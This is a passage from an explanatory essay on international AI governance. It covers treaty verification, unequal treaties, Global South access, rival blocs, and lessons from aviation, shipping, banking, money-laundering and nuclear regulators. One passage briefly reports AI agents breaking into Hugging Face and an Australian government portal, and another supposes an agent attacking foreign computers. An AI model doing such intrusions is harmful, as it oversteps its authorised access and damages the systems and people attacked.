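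2. Authoritarian states, which McBride and Thierer consider the greatest threat to global security, will never let a safety treaty bind them.
3. To catch violations, inspectors would need deep access to models, training data and code, and states are very unlikely to grant it.
4. The United States would therefore restrain itself while its rivals caught up or overtook it.

The second step of the argument is too strong. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. But under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty, but inspections had ended in 2001. Since an authoritarian government complied when others could check, the argument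 depends mostly on the third step.

McBride and Thierer contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose parts are scarce, expensive and hard to move. They concede that training a leading model is also very expensive, but say this is changing rapidly. For now, inspectors could learn a good deal by counting chips in large data centres, without reading any code. Checking a developer's safety tests would require more access, and the joint British and American tests of 2024 don't show that rivals would grant it.

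Cheating is also less damaging if the victim can respond. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach by one party allows the others to suspend their own duties. Suppose the United States and China both pause, with the United States six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimated. If China secretly continues at full speed and inspectors notice after two months, the United States resumes work with a lead of about four months. If inspectors take eight months to notice, China is two months ahead. The leading country can therefore accept the treaty only if inspectors would detect a violation before its lead disappeared. China has a similar worry, because secret American work during a pause would increase a lead it already finds too large.

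McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what counts as "safe" or "fair", since people disagree about these values even within one country. A rule about what a model may say could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. Like Patel's objection to vague legal terms, this objection has little force against a limit on training computation.

The White House accord has the weakness that McBride and Thierer find in treaties, since it works only as long as the companies keep their promises. But the government could replace the accord with a law, and there is no world legislature to do that for a failed treaty.

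### Two classes of state

Critics of unequal treaties usually start with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

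India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear material exempted India from their usual restrictions, although it had still not signed. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal treaty can last for decades and attract nearly every country. But a large country that expects to become powerful has a reason to stay out, and India's experience suggests that the resulting restrictions may not be permanent.

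The AI proposals create different kinds of inequality:

| Arrangement | Who is privileged | How another country can gain the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states that tested a device before 1967 | It can't |
| Jurisdictional certification | Certified countries; possibly also leading AI states with guaranteed board seats | By passing the audit; for the seats, by becoming a leader in AI |
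| Secure Chips Agreement | States that export advanced chips | It can buy chips by complying, but has to build a chip industry to join in the decisions |
| MIRI agreement | The United States and China | Only if both agree |

Certification is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because any country can earn a certificate. But the certification board could still divide members into classes. The MIRI agreement bans large training runs for everyone, including the two governments in charge, but those two alone make the binding decisions. Because the agreement lets people keep using existing models, the countries with the best models when it takes effect would also keep an advantage that no other country could legally match.

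Identical rules can also have unequal effects. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to incidents such as security breaches, while low-income countries have six, according to World Development Report 2026 figures that the UN envoy Gill cited (HeadTopics). If a common standard requires every member to have a competent regulator, a poor country may fail the audit because it can't find the staff, and then lose access to chips its hospitals and universities need.

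### What governments of the Global South want

Governments in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, often worry more about never getting to use frontier AI than about it going wrong. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that prioritised affordable internet connections, computing infrastructure and training for workers and officials. The earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France had mainly reflected the concerns of rich Western countries, such as safety standards and existential risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

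The signatories wanted to spread AI resources beyond a few advanced economies, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). The United States, Britain, China, Russia and the EU all endorsed the text. This was probably easier because it has no legal force, so a government could support wider access without having to sell chips to other countries. South Africa, Brazil and India had pressed for similar aims at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The United States did not attend and declined to join the leaders' declaration, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

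In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Its sponsors, who included Russia, Belarus and North Korea, wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI and opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise it. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The account on the Russian news site CNews relies mostly on a Russian diplomat, who said Western countries had objected above all to the passages on sharing technology. Some may have voted against the resolution because they disliked its sponsors, so the vote is a poor measure of how many governments oppose wider access.

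India's position may matter most because it has a large market and strong ties with both camps. It did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call. The essay in The Indian Express advises India to join any open framework but to accept oversight only in exchange for fair access to computing power and models. It also recommends that India seek a seat in any system for reporting incidents, since harm that starts elsewhere will reach Indian markets.

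This bargain resembles the one in the nuclear treaty and has the same difficulty, because more access to dangerous technology means more places to inspect. But a clinic in Kenya that wants help with diagnoses only needs a model's answers, not a copy of it or 10,000 chips. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse and correct faults. The clinic then depends on a foreign company, whose government could order it to stop the service. A treaty could deal with this by requiring members to keep supplying any country that follows the rules, and by barring chip exporters from demanding unrelated favours.

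Poor countries would also need money for their regulators. An office of 40 specialists at $100,000 each costs $4 million a year, so 50 offices would cost $200 million a year, a fifth of the cost of one $1 billion training run. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building up national expertise, and a UN-supported network already includes 27 training and research centres in five regions (WAM). If the companies or rich countries paid, they could threaten to stop paying, so the fund would need a fixed source of income.

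### Rival clubs

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier and will host its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

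By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members. China's parliament had been the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, and a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (Yicai). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti.

WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). These aims do not limit any developer. President Xi presented the organisation as a response to the Global South and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also spoke against stretching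 the idea of national security in AI. American export controls were keeping the best chips out of China at the time.

For a government with no AI industry, a training place is more useful than taking part in a debate about superintelligence. WAICO also gives members a formal role, which they don't have in the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology alone and that every nation needed a seat at the table (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). But WAICO is a Chinese initiative with its headquarters in China, and China has the largest AI industry of any member. The other members' influence will depend on the organisation's voting rules and budget.

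The United States has its own group of partners. On 15 November, it and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI, including energy, transport and digital networks. The others were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The initiative, Pax Silica, doesn't regulate AI models, but if the Netherlands joined, it would bring together most of the countries whose exports Belfield's chip agreement depends on, without a UN vote or an agency to decide who deserves chips.

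Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, thinks countries outside the main blocs have no good model to follow, since adopting one bloc's approach also means taking on its defects. In his account, China can enforce its rules but puts the party above human rights, the United States has the technology but governs it weakly, and the EU takes rights most seriously but builds few of the leading systems.

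So far governments have avoided choosing between clubs. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish–Norwegian call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the call and the American declaration. They can do this because none of the texts yet commits them to much. They would have to choose if one club required its members to refuse AI products from another, as certification would.

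### Would several regimes be safer than one?

Some scholars see an advantage in overlapping clubs. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared AI with older international regimes. They found that a central body can have more political influence and avoid duplicated work. It can also be slow to set up and hard to change, and it has to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They concluded that a well-designed central institution for a coherent set of problems could help, but getting locked into a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

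They also found that fragmentation can put poorer and less powerful states at a disadvantage. A rich country can send experts to a dozen AI bodies, while a poor one may struggle to staff two. Governments can also choose the forum that suits them, and powerful governments have more forums to choose from.

The legal scholar Roberta Romano made a related argument about banks in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Under the Basel rules of the 2000s, which many countries shared, a bank typically needed $8 of its own capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. Romano argued that such rules encouraged banks around the world to follow similar strategies, so when the regulators were wrong, the banks got into trouble together. She proposed letting a country depart from the common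 rules, with other countries reviewing the departure and ending it if it endangered the whole system.

A calculation shows when this reasoning works for AI. Suppose five countries each have a regulator with a 20 per cent chance of a serious error, such as approving a dangerous kind of model, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all five err is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the five share one rule instead, it fails everywhere with a probability of 20 per cent and nowhere with a probability of 80 per cent. A combination is possible too, in which a shared minimum applies and each country also makes its own check. A country then fails only if both are wrong:

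| | Five separate rules | One shared rule | Shared minimum plus national checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five countries fail | 0.03 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.006 per cent |
| At least one fails | 67 per cent | 20 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Average number that fail | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Take a harm that stays local, such as software that wrongly refuses people welfare payments. On average one country fails under either of the first two arrangements, so separate rules don't reduce the number of mistakes. But with separate rules, four countries can usually still help the fifth, and people can see which rule works. Suppose a country notices its error after two years if its neighbours do better, but after six years if every country has the same rule. The expected damage is then two country-years of bad regulation with separate rules and six with a shared one.

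The result reverses if one lax country endangers all five, as it would with an engineered pathogen, even if the other four regulate correctly. The probability that everyone is at risk is then 67 per cent under separate rules, against 20 per cent under a shared one. To do as well as the shared rule, each separate regulator would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4.4 per cent.

The weakest assumption here is that regulators fail independently. They read the same research, listen to the same companies and copy each other's laws. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all five rely on the same advice, the chance that they all fail together rises from 0.03 per cent to 10 per cent, and the chance that at least one fails is still 44 per cent. Countries that copy each other without any agreement can therefore run much of the risk of a common mistake and still leave gaps.

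The combination does best in the table, but requiring two approvals also makes regulators more likely to block something useful. If each layer has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a safe medical model, a company that needs both approvals has a 36 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal. National officials might also stop checking carefully because they trust the shared minimum, in which case the results in the third column would be the same as those in the second.

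Splitting the UN's work on cyber security between rival forums did less damage than one might have feared. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and by 2015 had agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next group failed to agree, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two competing tracks, one sponsored by Russia and open to all members, the other backed by the United States. Both confirmed the same 11 norms in 2021, according to The Indian Express. But after nearly two decades the talks had still produced no enforceable rule, and that would be a long time to wait for one on AI.

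### Consent and its limits

Supporters of a treaty answer the sovereignty objection by arguing that joining one is a sovereign act. The classic precedent is the case of the steamship *Wimbledon*, which Germany refused to let through the Kiel Canal in 1921. Germany argued that its treaty duty to open the canal could not override its rights as a neutral state. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and held that the right to enter into international commitments is part of sovereignty. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore reasoned similarly about the Finnish–Norwegian call, writing that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A small country that can't regulate foreign developers alone gains some control by agreeing on rules with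 others.

The reply works well for the United States, because American voters would keep the final say that Kratsios wants for them. The Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and under American law Congress can override it with a later statute, although the country would then breach its international duties.

The argument from consent works less well for weaker countries. The treaty in the *Wimbledon* case was the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had signed under the threat of renewed war. Modern law treats a treaty as void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening force, but has no equally clear rule for economic pressure. If Meridia, the invented country, joins a certification scheme to avoid losing $4 billion of exports, its signature is valid, though its parliament may have seen no real alternative. Under Article XII of the MIRI agreement, even a country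 that never consented to the limits on training could face an air strike for exceeding them.

Voting rules can limit domination among the countries that do join. Imagine an organisation with 100 members, of which ten have frontier developers or essential chip factories and 90 have neither:

| Voting rule | Can the ten overrule the 90? | Can the 90 overrule the ten? | Votes needed to block a decision |
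|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | No | Yes | 50 |
| Votes in proportion to computing power | Yes | No | The United States alone, if it has more than half |
| Unanimity | No | No | 1 |
| A majority of the ten and a majority of the 90 | No | No | 5 of the ten, or 45 of the 90 |

The last rule fits the problem best, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, already uses something like it. Its members can tighten limits on substances it already controls by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. For AI, the rule would stop the leading states from writing a standard that shuts out newcomers and the other states from voting themselves access to everybody's models.

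Such a vote matters only if powerful members accept the result. The United States and China could leave, or never join, and both have other ways to get what they want. A voting rule also doesn't help the 90 judge a proposed threshold if the leading states keep the technical reasons for it secret.

### Whether governments would agree at all

Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March 2026 that the political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination "close to impossible" on many questions, although they think agreement is possible in narrow areas. They attribute this to governments' interests rather than to badly designed proposals. The United States has no reason to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home if it wants to. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up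 a trained model. Developing countries depend on the United States and China for technology and put access before regulation. Negotiators who need everyone's consent settle on what the least willing government will accept.

Some of these obstacles depend on the proposal. An audit of a country's regulator, or a count of its chips, doesn't require foreigners to see any model weights. The American objection is harder to design around. According to a Greek news report, Enikos' *AI*, President Stubb of Finland told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN system, but was leaving this open so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. That might help with a government that dislikes the UN, but it won't help with one that rejects any global regulator.

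Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break the deadlock, for example if AI failures froze the financial markets. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. But crises don't reliably produce good rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. The 1986 conventions were also modest. They required states to warn each other of accidents and offered help, but created no authority over reactors.

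Events since March give this theory only limited support. AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and the disclosures helped bring about the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Bridgetown summit, but they had not led to a binding limit on frontier AI by the end of November. Perhaps the damage was too small to count as the kind of crisis Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. If so, their route to agreement requires a worse disaster first, and it would fail if that disaster killed everyone.

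They recommend preparing treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly, giving national safety institutes formal emergency powers, and building technical means to shut models down. They want governments to define in advance what would trigger those powers, and to keep the powers under democratic control. Planning ahead matters because a crisis speeds up agreement partly by weakening vetoes, and a veto may be the only protection a small country has. If governments settle the triggers and an end date beforehand, each parliament can examine what it is accepting. If they wait until the week after a disaster, the countries with the chips and the experts would probably write the text, and the others would have only a few days to sign.

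## What existing international regulators show

Governments have run international regulators for decades, and several of the AI proposals copy them. Trager and colleagues modelled jurisdictional certification on three of them: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the shipping regulator IMO (International Maritime Organization), and FATF, the body against money laundering. Belfield and President Stubb looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead. The Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks, is a common example among people who worry about capture. The records of these five bodies show whether their rules worked, who gained influence over them, and whether their authority grew beyond what governments had first agreed to. Governments gave each of them a different share of the three powers:

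| Body | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO (aviation) | ICAO's members | National regulators check airlines; ICAO audits the regulators | National regulators; other countries can ban airlines |
| IMO (shipping) | IMO's members | The country where a ship is registered, and the ports it visits | The same countries |
| Basel Committee (banks) | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | National supervisors; since 2012 the committee also reviews its members' rules | National supervisors |
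| FATF (money laundering) | FATF's members | Teams of officials from other countries | FATF lists a country; banks and governments then treat it as a risk |
| IAEA (nuclear material) | Treaties, and an agreement with each country | IAEA inspectors | The UN Security Council, if it chooses to |

None of the five can fine a company or shut one down. FATF comes closest to combining all three powers, although no treaty established it.

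### Aviation: audits of national regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports, and a country that departs from a standard has to tell the others. Since 1999 it has audited national aviation regulators, which oversee the airlines themselves. These audits are the closest existing counterpart to certification by an International AI Organization (IAIO).

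Auditors go through a long list of questions about a country's laws, staff and inspections, and the score is the percentage with a satisfactory answer. ICAO (2025) reported that by the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 members, with an average score of 67.71 per cent. Fifty-four countries scored below 60 per cent. Countries did worst at resolving known safety problems, the same failing for which Meridia lost its certificate in the invented example.

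Average scores in the areas that ICAO audits rose by about 8 points between 2014 and 2024, but individual countries' scores often fall. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, scores rose in 25 countries, by an average of 11 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 17 points, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number projected if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from the previous 25 years. Accidents fell, although the projection rose with traffic. But the rate might have kept falling anyway as aircraft and training improved, and ICAO itself credits several efforts besides its audits. Figures for a single year are even weaker evidence. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, fatal accidents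 on scheduled flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

A score is also only a rough guide to how safe a country's aviation is. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported that the country's latest audit found no significant safety issues, yet its score was 70.05 per cent, barely above the world average and lower than in its previous audit. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that even the most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a country supervises its aviation too little, but not necessarily that a particular airline is dangerous.

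ICAO can't punish a country that does badly in a safety audit, but other governments can. In 2015 it found a significant safety concern in Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, the American regulator downgraded the country's safety rating, and Thailand set up a new aviation authority. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. Pressure of the kind Trager and colleagues propose can work even if it isn't automatic. It has less effect on a country that already faces such restrictions. Russia, for example, was one of six countries with unresolved concerns at the end of 2024, but Western governments had already closed their airspace to its airlines in 2022.

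The audits also depend on the countries they examine. Governments lend ICAO many of its auditors and can ask to postpone an audit, as they did for about 30 per cent of security audits between 2022 and 2024. ICAO completed 36 full safety audits in those three years. At that pace it would need 16 years to audit every member, and an AI developer could train many generations of models in that time.

ICAO's authority has grown slowly and with its members' approval. Its safety reviews were voluntary and confidential in the 1990s. Governments made them compulsory in 1999, added security audits after the attacks of September 2001, and later let the public see each country's safety scores.

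### The Boeing 737 MAX

The manufacturer's home country, not ICAO, approves an aircraft, and other countries accept most of its work under agreements between regulators, a form of mutual recognition. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was close to stalling, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, both after faulty sensor readings, killed 346 people.

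The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. One national regulator's weakness had put passengers at risk in every country that accepted its approval. Critics expect this kind of shared error from a global regulator, but here it occurred under a system of national ones.

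But the other regulators had kept the right to ground the aircraft. China grounded it the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for acting. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash and after dozens of other countries had done so. A world agency with sole authority to ground aircraft might have acted as early as China or as late as the FAA, and passengers everywhere would have depended on its decision. The European regulator also ran its own tests before it let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

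The conditional treaty for AI would work similarly, with the American institute testing American models on behalf of the other members. The MAX case is a reason for those members to keep the right to suspend a model at home without first persuading the institute that approved it. That right would protect them less than it does in aviation, because Australia can keep a grounded aircraft out of its airspace but can't shut down an agent that runs in an American data centre and attacks Australian computers over the internet.

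### Shipping: company staff in government delegations

Governments negotiate the rules for ships at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), usually by consensus. If consensus fails, a majority can adopt binding rules, and countries can then enforce them even against ships from states that voted no or never joined. Prehn (2025), a doctoral researcher who came to the IMO through the trade association Danish Maritime, describes the process this way.

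The rules against oil pollution have a good record. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, by the tanker owners' count. National laws that made owners pay for the damage also helped. Progress on climate rules has been much slower. The Kyoto Protocol gave the IMO the task of limiting shipping's greenhouse gases in 1997, but its members adopted the first mandatory measures only in 2011, against fierce resistance from China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

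Some critics blamed the shipping companies. *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), by the British think tank InfluenceMap, found business representatives in 31 per cent of national delegations at a meeting of the environment committee (31 out of 100, according to DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry*). The anti-corruption group Transparency International (2018) counted 312 participants from trade associations and 64 from civil society organisations at the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees. Company employees in a national delegation can even determine their government's position, and no conflict-of-interest rules apply to them, according to the group's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change*.

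The delegations to the environment committee in 2017 and 2018 show how much practice varied:

| Country and meeting | Delegates | Of these, from the companies or associations named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, July 2017 | 12 | 8 from the private firm that runs its ship register | 67 per cent |
| Greece, April 2018 | 10 | 4 from the shipowners' union | 40 per cent |
| Denmark, April 2018 | 24 | 4 from the shipping company Maersk, 2 from a shipping association | 25 per cent |
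| Brazil, April 2018 | 21 | 5 from the mining company Vale | 24 per cent |
| Japan, April 2018 | 45 | 7 from the shipowners' association | 16 per cent |

The figures for the Marshall Islands come from Transparency International, and the rest come from *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, by the shipping researchers Psaraftis and Kontovas. The two researchers also found that DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, had ten people at the 2018 meeting, spread across the German delegation, the Norwegian delegation and the company's trade association. The list of participants sometimes left out a person's real employer.

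Seats in a delegation don't prove capture. *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (Marine Link, 2017) records that the IMO's Secretary-General rejected InfluenceMap's findings and that the IMO said each state chooses its own delegates. Psaraftis and Kontovas think the lack of rules may unduly favour some groups, but they found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow down the climate rules. They note that InfluenceMap marked organisations down for criticising a climate measure, even for technical or safety reasons. Greece controls the world's largest fleet but ranked only 17th in proposals to the two main committees. An umbrella group of environmental organisations and researchers brought 29 people in 2018, more than any single shipowners' association, though those associations brought 47 in total. Psaraftis and Kontovas rely partly on their own experience at the IMO and call their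 results conjectures.

In April 2025 governments backed a framework that would charge ships for emissions above a limit. Before the final vote in October, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and port taxes, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Independent en Español's *Posponen hasta 2027 la decisión sobre una tarifa global a emisiones* adds that the threats included sanctions and visa restrictions. This pressure came from a government, which doesn't fit the picture of an industry blocking its regulator. The talks failed again on 4 December 2026, so no carbon price can start before 2029.

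The International Chamber of Shipping, which InfluenceMap had accused of leading the opposition, said this time that it was disappointed and wanted regulatory certainty (The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*). German shipowners also support global rules (cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*). Their motive is partly commercial, because European owners already face similar rules at home and their competitors don't.

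Ship registers give some small states unusual power at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing. In 2018, five states with open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, had 52 per cent of that tonnage. One of them, Malta, belongs to the EU, so the five may never act together. But an AI organisation that weighted votes by computing power would create the same kind of veto, and a country could gain votes by attracting foreign data centres.

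The IMO has become more open since these reports. Journalists may now quote delegations, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO loosens media rules in transparency push*. In July 2024 the IMO Council, its governing body between assemblies, decided to publish its documents and live-stream its plenary meetings, but not votes or working groups (IMO's *Council, 132nd session (C 132), 8-12 July 2024* (2024)). However, governments can still appoint company employees as delegates.

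### Banking: letting banks measure their own risks

The central banks of ten rich countries founded the Basel Committee in 1974. Its standards deal mainly with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. They have no legal force until a country puts them into its own law.

Basel II, the 2004 agreement, let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and so how much capital they needed. The political scientist Ranjit Lall, who later co-wrote the certification proposal with Trager, argued in *From failure to failure* (2012) that large international banks had captured the negotiations. Their lobby group reached the Basel Committee early, while smaller banks and those in poorer countries arrived after the main choices had been made. A trial calculation by American regulators fits his account, as it suggested that the new rules would cut the participating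 banks' required capital by about 15 per cent overall.

Kevin Young examined the same lobbying in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012) and found that the committee had often resisted what the banks asked for. Supervisors also had their own reason to want better measures of risk, because the first Basel agreement, of 1988, required the same capital for loans to sound and shaky companies, which encouraged banks to prefer riskier loans. The committee also multiplied the models' results by 1.06 to stop total capital from falling. The banks had good access and got a method that suited them, but it is hard to know whether supervisors would have chosen it anyway.

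AI regulators could face the same choice. If they lack the expertise to design safety tests, they may let developers design their own, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the regulators did so out of necessity or under pressure.

The 2008 financial crisis showed the danger of many firms relying on similar models. Since the late 1990s banks had been allowed to use models to set the capital for their trading. Suppose a bank's model estimates a 1 per cent chance of losing more than $100 million in ten days, and the rule requires three times that amount, $300 million, in capital. If prices start to swing twice as much, the loss estimate doubles to $200 million and the bank needs $600 million in capital. It can reduce this by selling risky assets, but other banks with similar models have to sell too. Their sales push prices down further, and every bank's loss estimate rises again. Many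 models used data from only a few calm years, so before the crisis they made such losses look extremely unlikely.

Basel II deserves only a small part of the blame. American banks had not yet adopted it when the crisis began in 2007, and European banks had barely started. Afterwards the committee more than doubled the minimum for the safest kind of capital, which suggests that the rules could be tightened despite whatever influence the banks had.

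The Basel Committee's reach grew without a new mandate. More than 100 countries adopted its Basel II banking rules or planned to, although most had no seat on the committee. Brazil, China and India joined it only in 2009. Governments copied the rules partly because investors and international lenders expected them to.

### Money laundering: compliance without a treaty

The G7, a group of seven rich countries, set up FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Its 40 recommendations don't legally bind any country, so FATF relies on public lists of countries with serious shortcomings. It named 15 countries and territories in 2000 and later added eight more. By 2006, all 23 had changed their laws enough to get off the list.

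The lists work because banks become wary of customers in a listed country. A study for the International Monetary Fund by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that even the milder "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output. The country never consented to this penalty and cannot appeal it in court.

FATF has changed laws much more than it has stopped crime. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many did not apply them effectively. The UN's crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of criminal money. If auditors judged compliance with an AI standard mainly by reading countries' laws, the same gap between rules and results could appear.

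Governments have also used FATF's standards against their critics. After the September 2001 attacks, FATF expanded its work to cover terrorist financing and described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Some governments cited this when they restricted the funding of charities and campaign groups. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of 57 people and organisations, including journalists and human-rights groups. FATF narrowed its recommendation on non-profits in 2016, and in 2021 it acknowledged that countries were misapplying its standards to suppress them. It revised the recommendation again in 2023 to stress that measures must be proportionate.

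Serbia's government decided to examine those accounts without an order from FATF, but it could present the decision as part of an international duty. An AI treaty that required countries to keep records on researchers or cloud customers would give governments the same excuse. The treaty's auditors should therefore mark a country down for excessive enforcement as well as weak enforcement.

FATF is also the clearest case of growing authority. It began with drug money and later took on terrorist financing, then the financing of weapons of mass destruction and cryptocurrencies. Its members used to renew its mandate for limited periods, but in 2019 they made it open-ended.

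### Nuclear safeguards: what inspectors could not see

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none is missing. They weigh the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors have reason for alarm if a country declares 500 kilograms and they find only 475.

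Iraq passed international nuclear inspections in the 1980s while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a research centre near Baghdad that the inspectors visited. The inspectors checked what Iraq had declared and had little power to look elsewhere. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

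In 1997 the IAEA's members approved a stronger set of rules, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it has to declare more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit additional places, usually at a day's notice, and take samples to check for traces of secret work. But each country decides whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have done so. Iran stopped applying it in 2021, and after the air strikes of June 2025 its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency.

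The inspectors can't make governments act on their findings either. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Governments can also ignore a finding that a country is innocent. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and the inspectors turned out to be right. This record gives little support to the fear that international inspectors will dominate powerful states, and more to the complaint that those states decide which findings to act on.

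Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Their common reservations are that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Some answer that inspectors could track chips as they track uranium, but chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Releasing a trained model also has no nuclear equivalent. Inspectors can discover a uranium theft by weighing what remains, but they can't detect a copied model by checking for something missing, because the original is still there.

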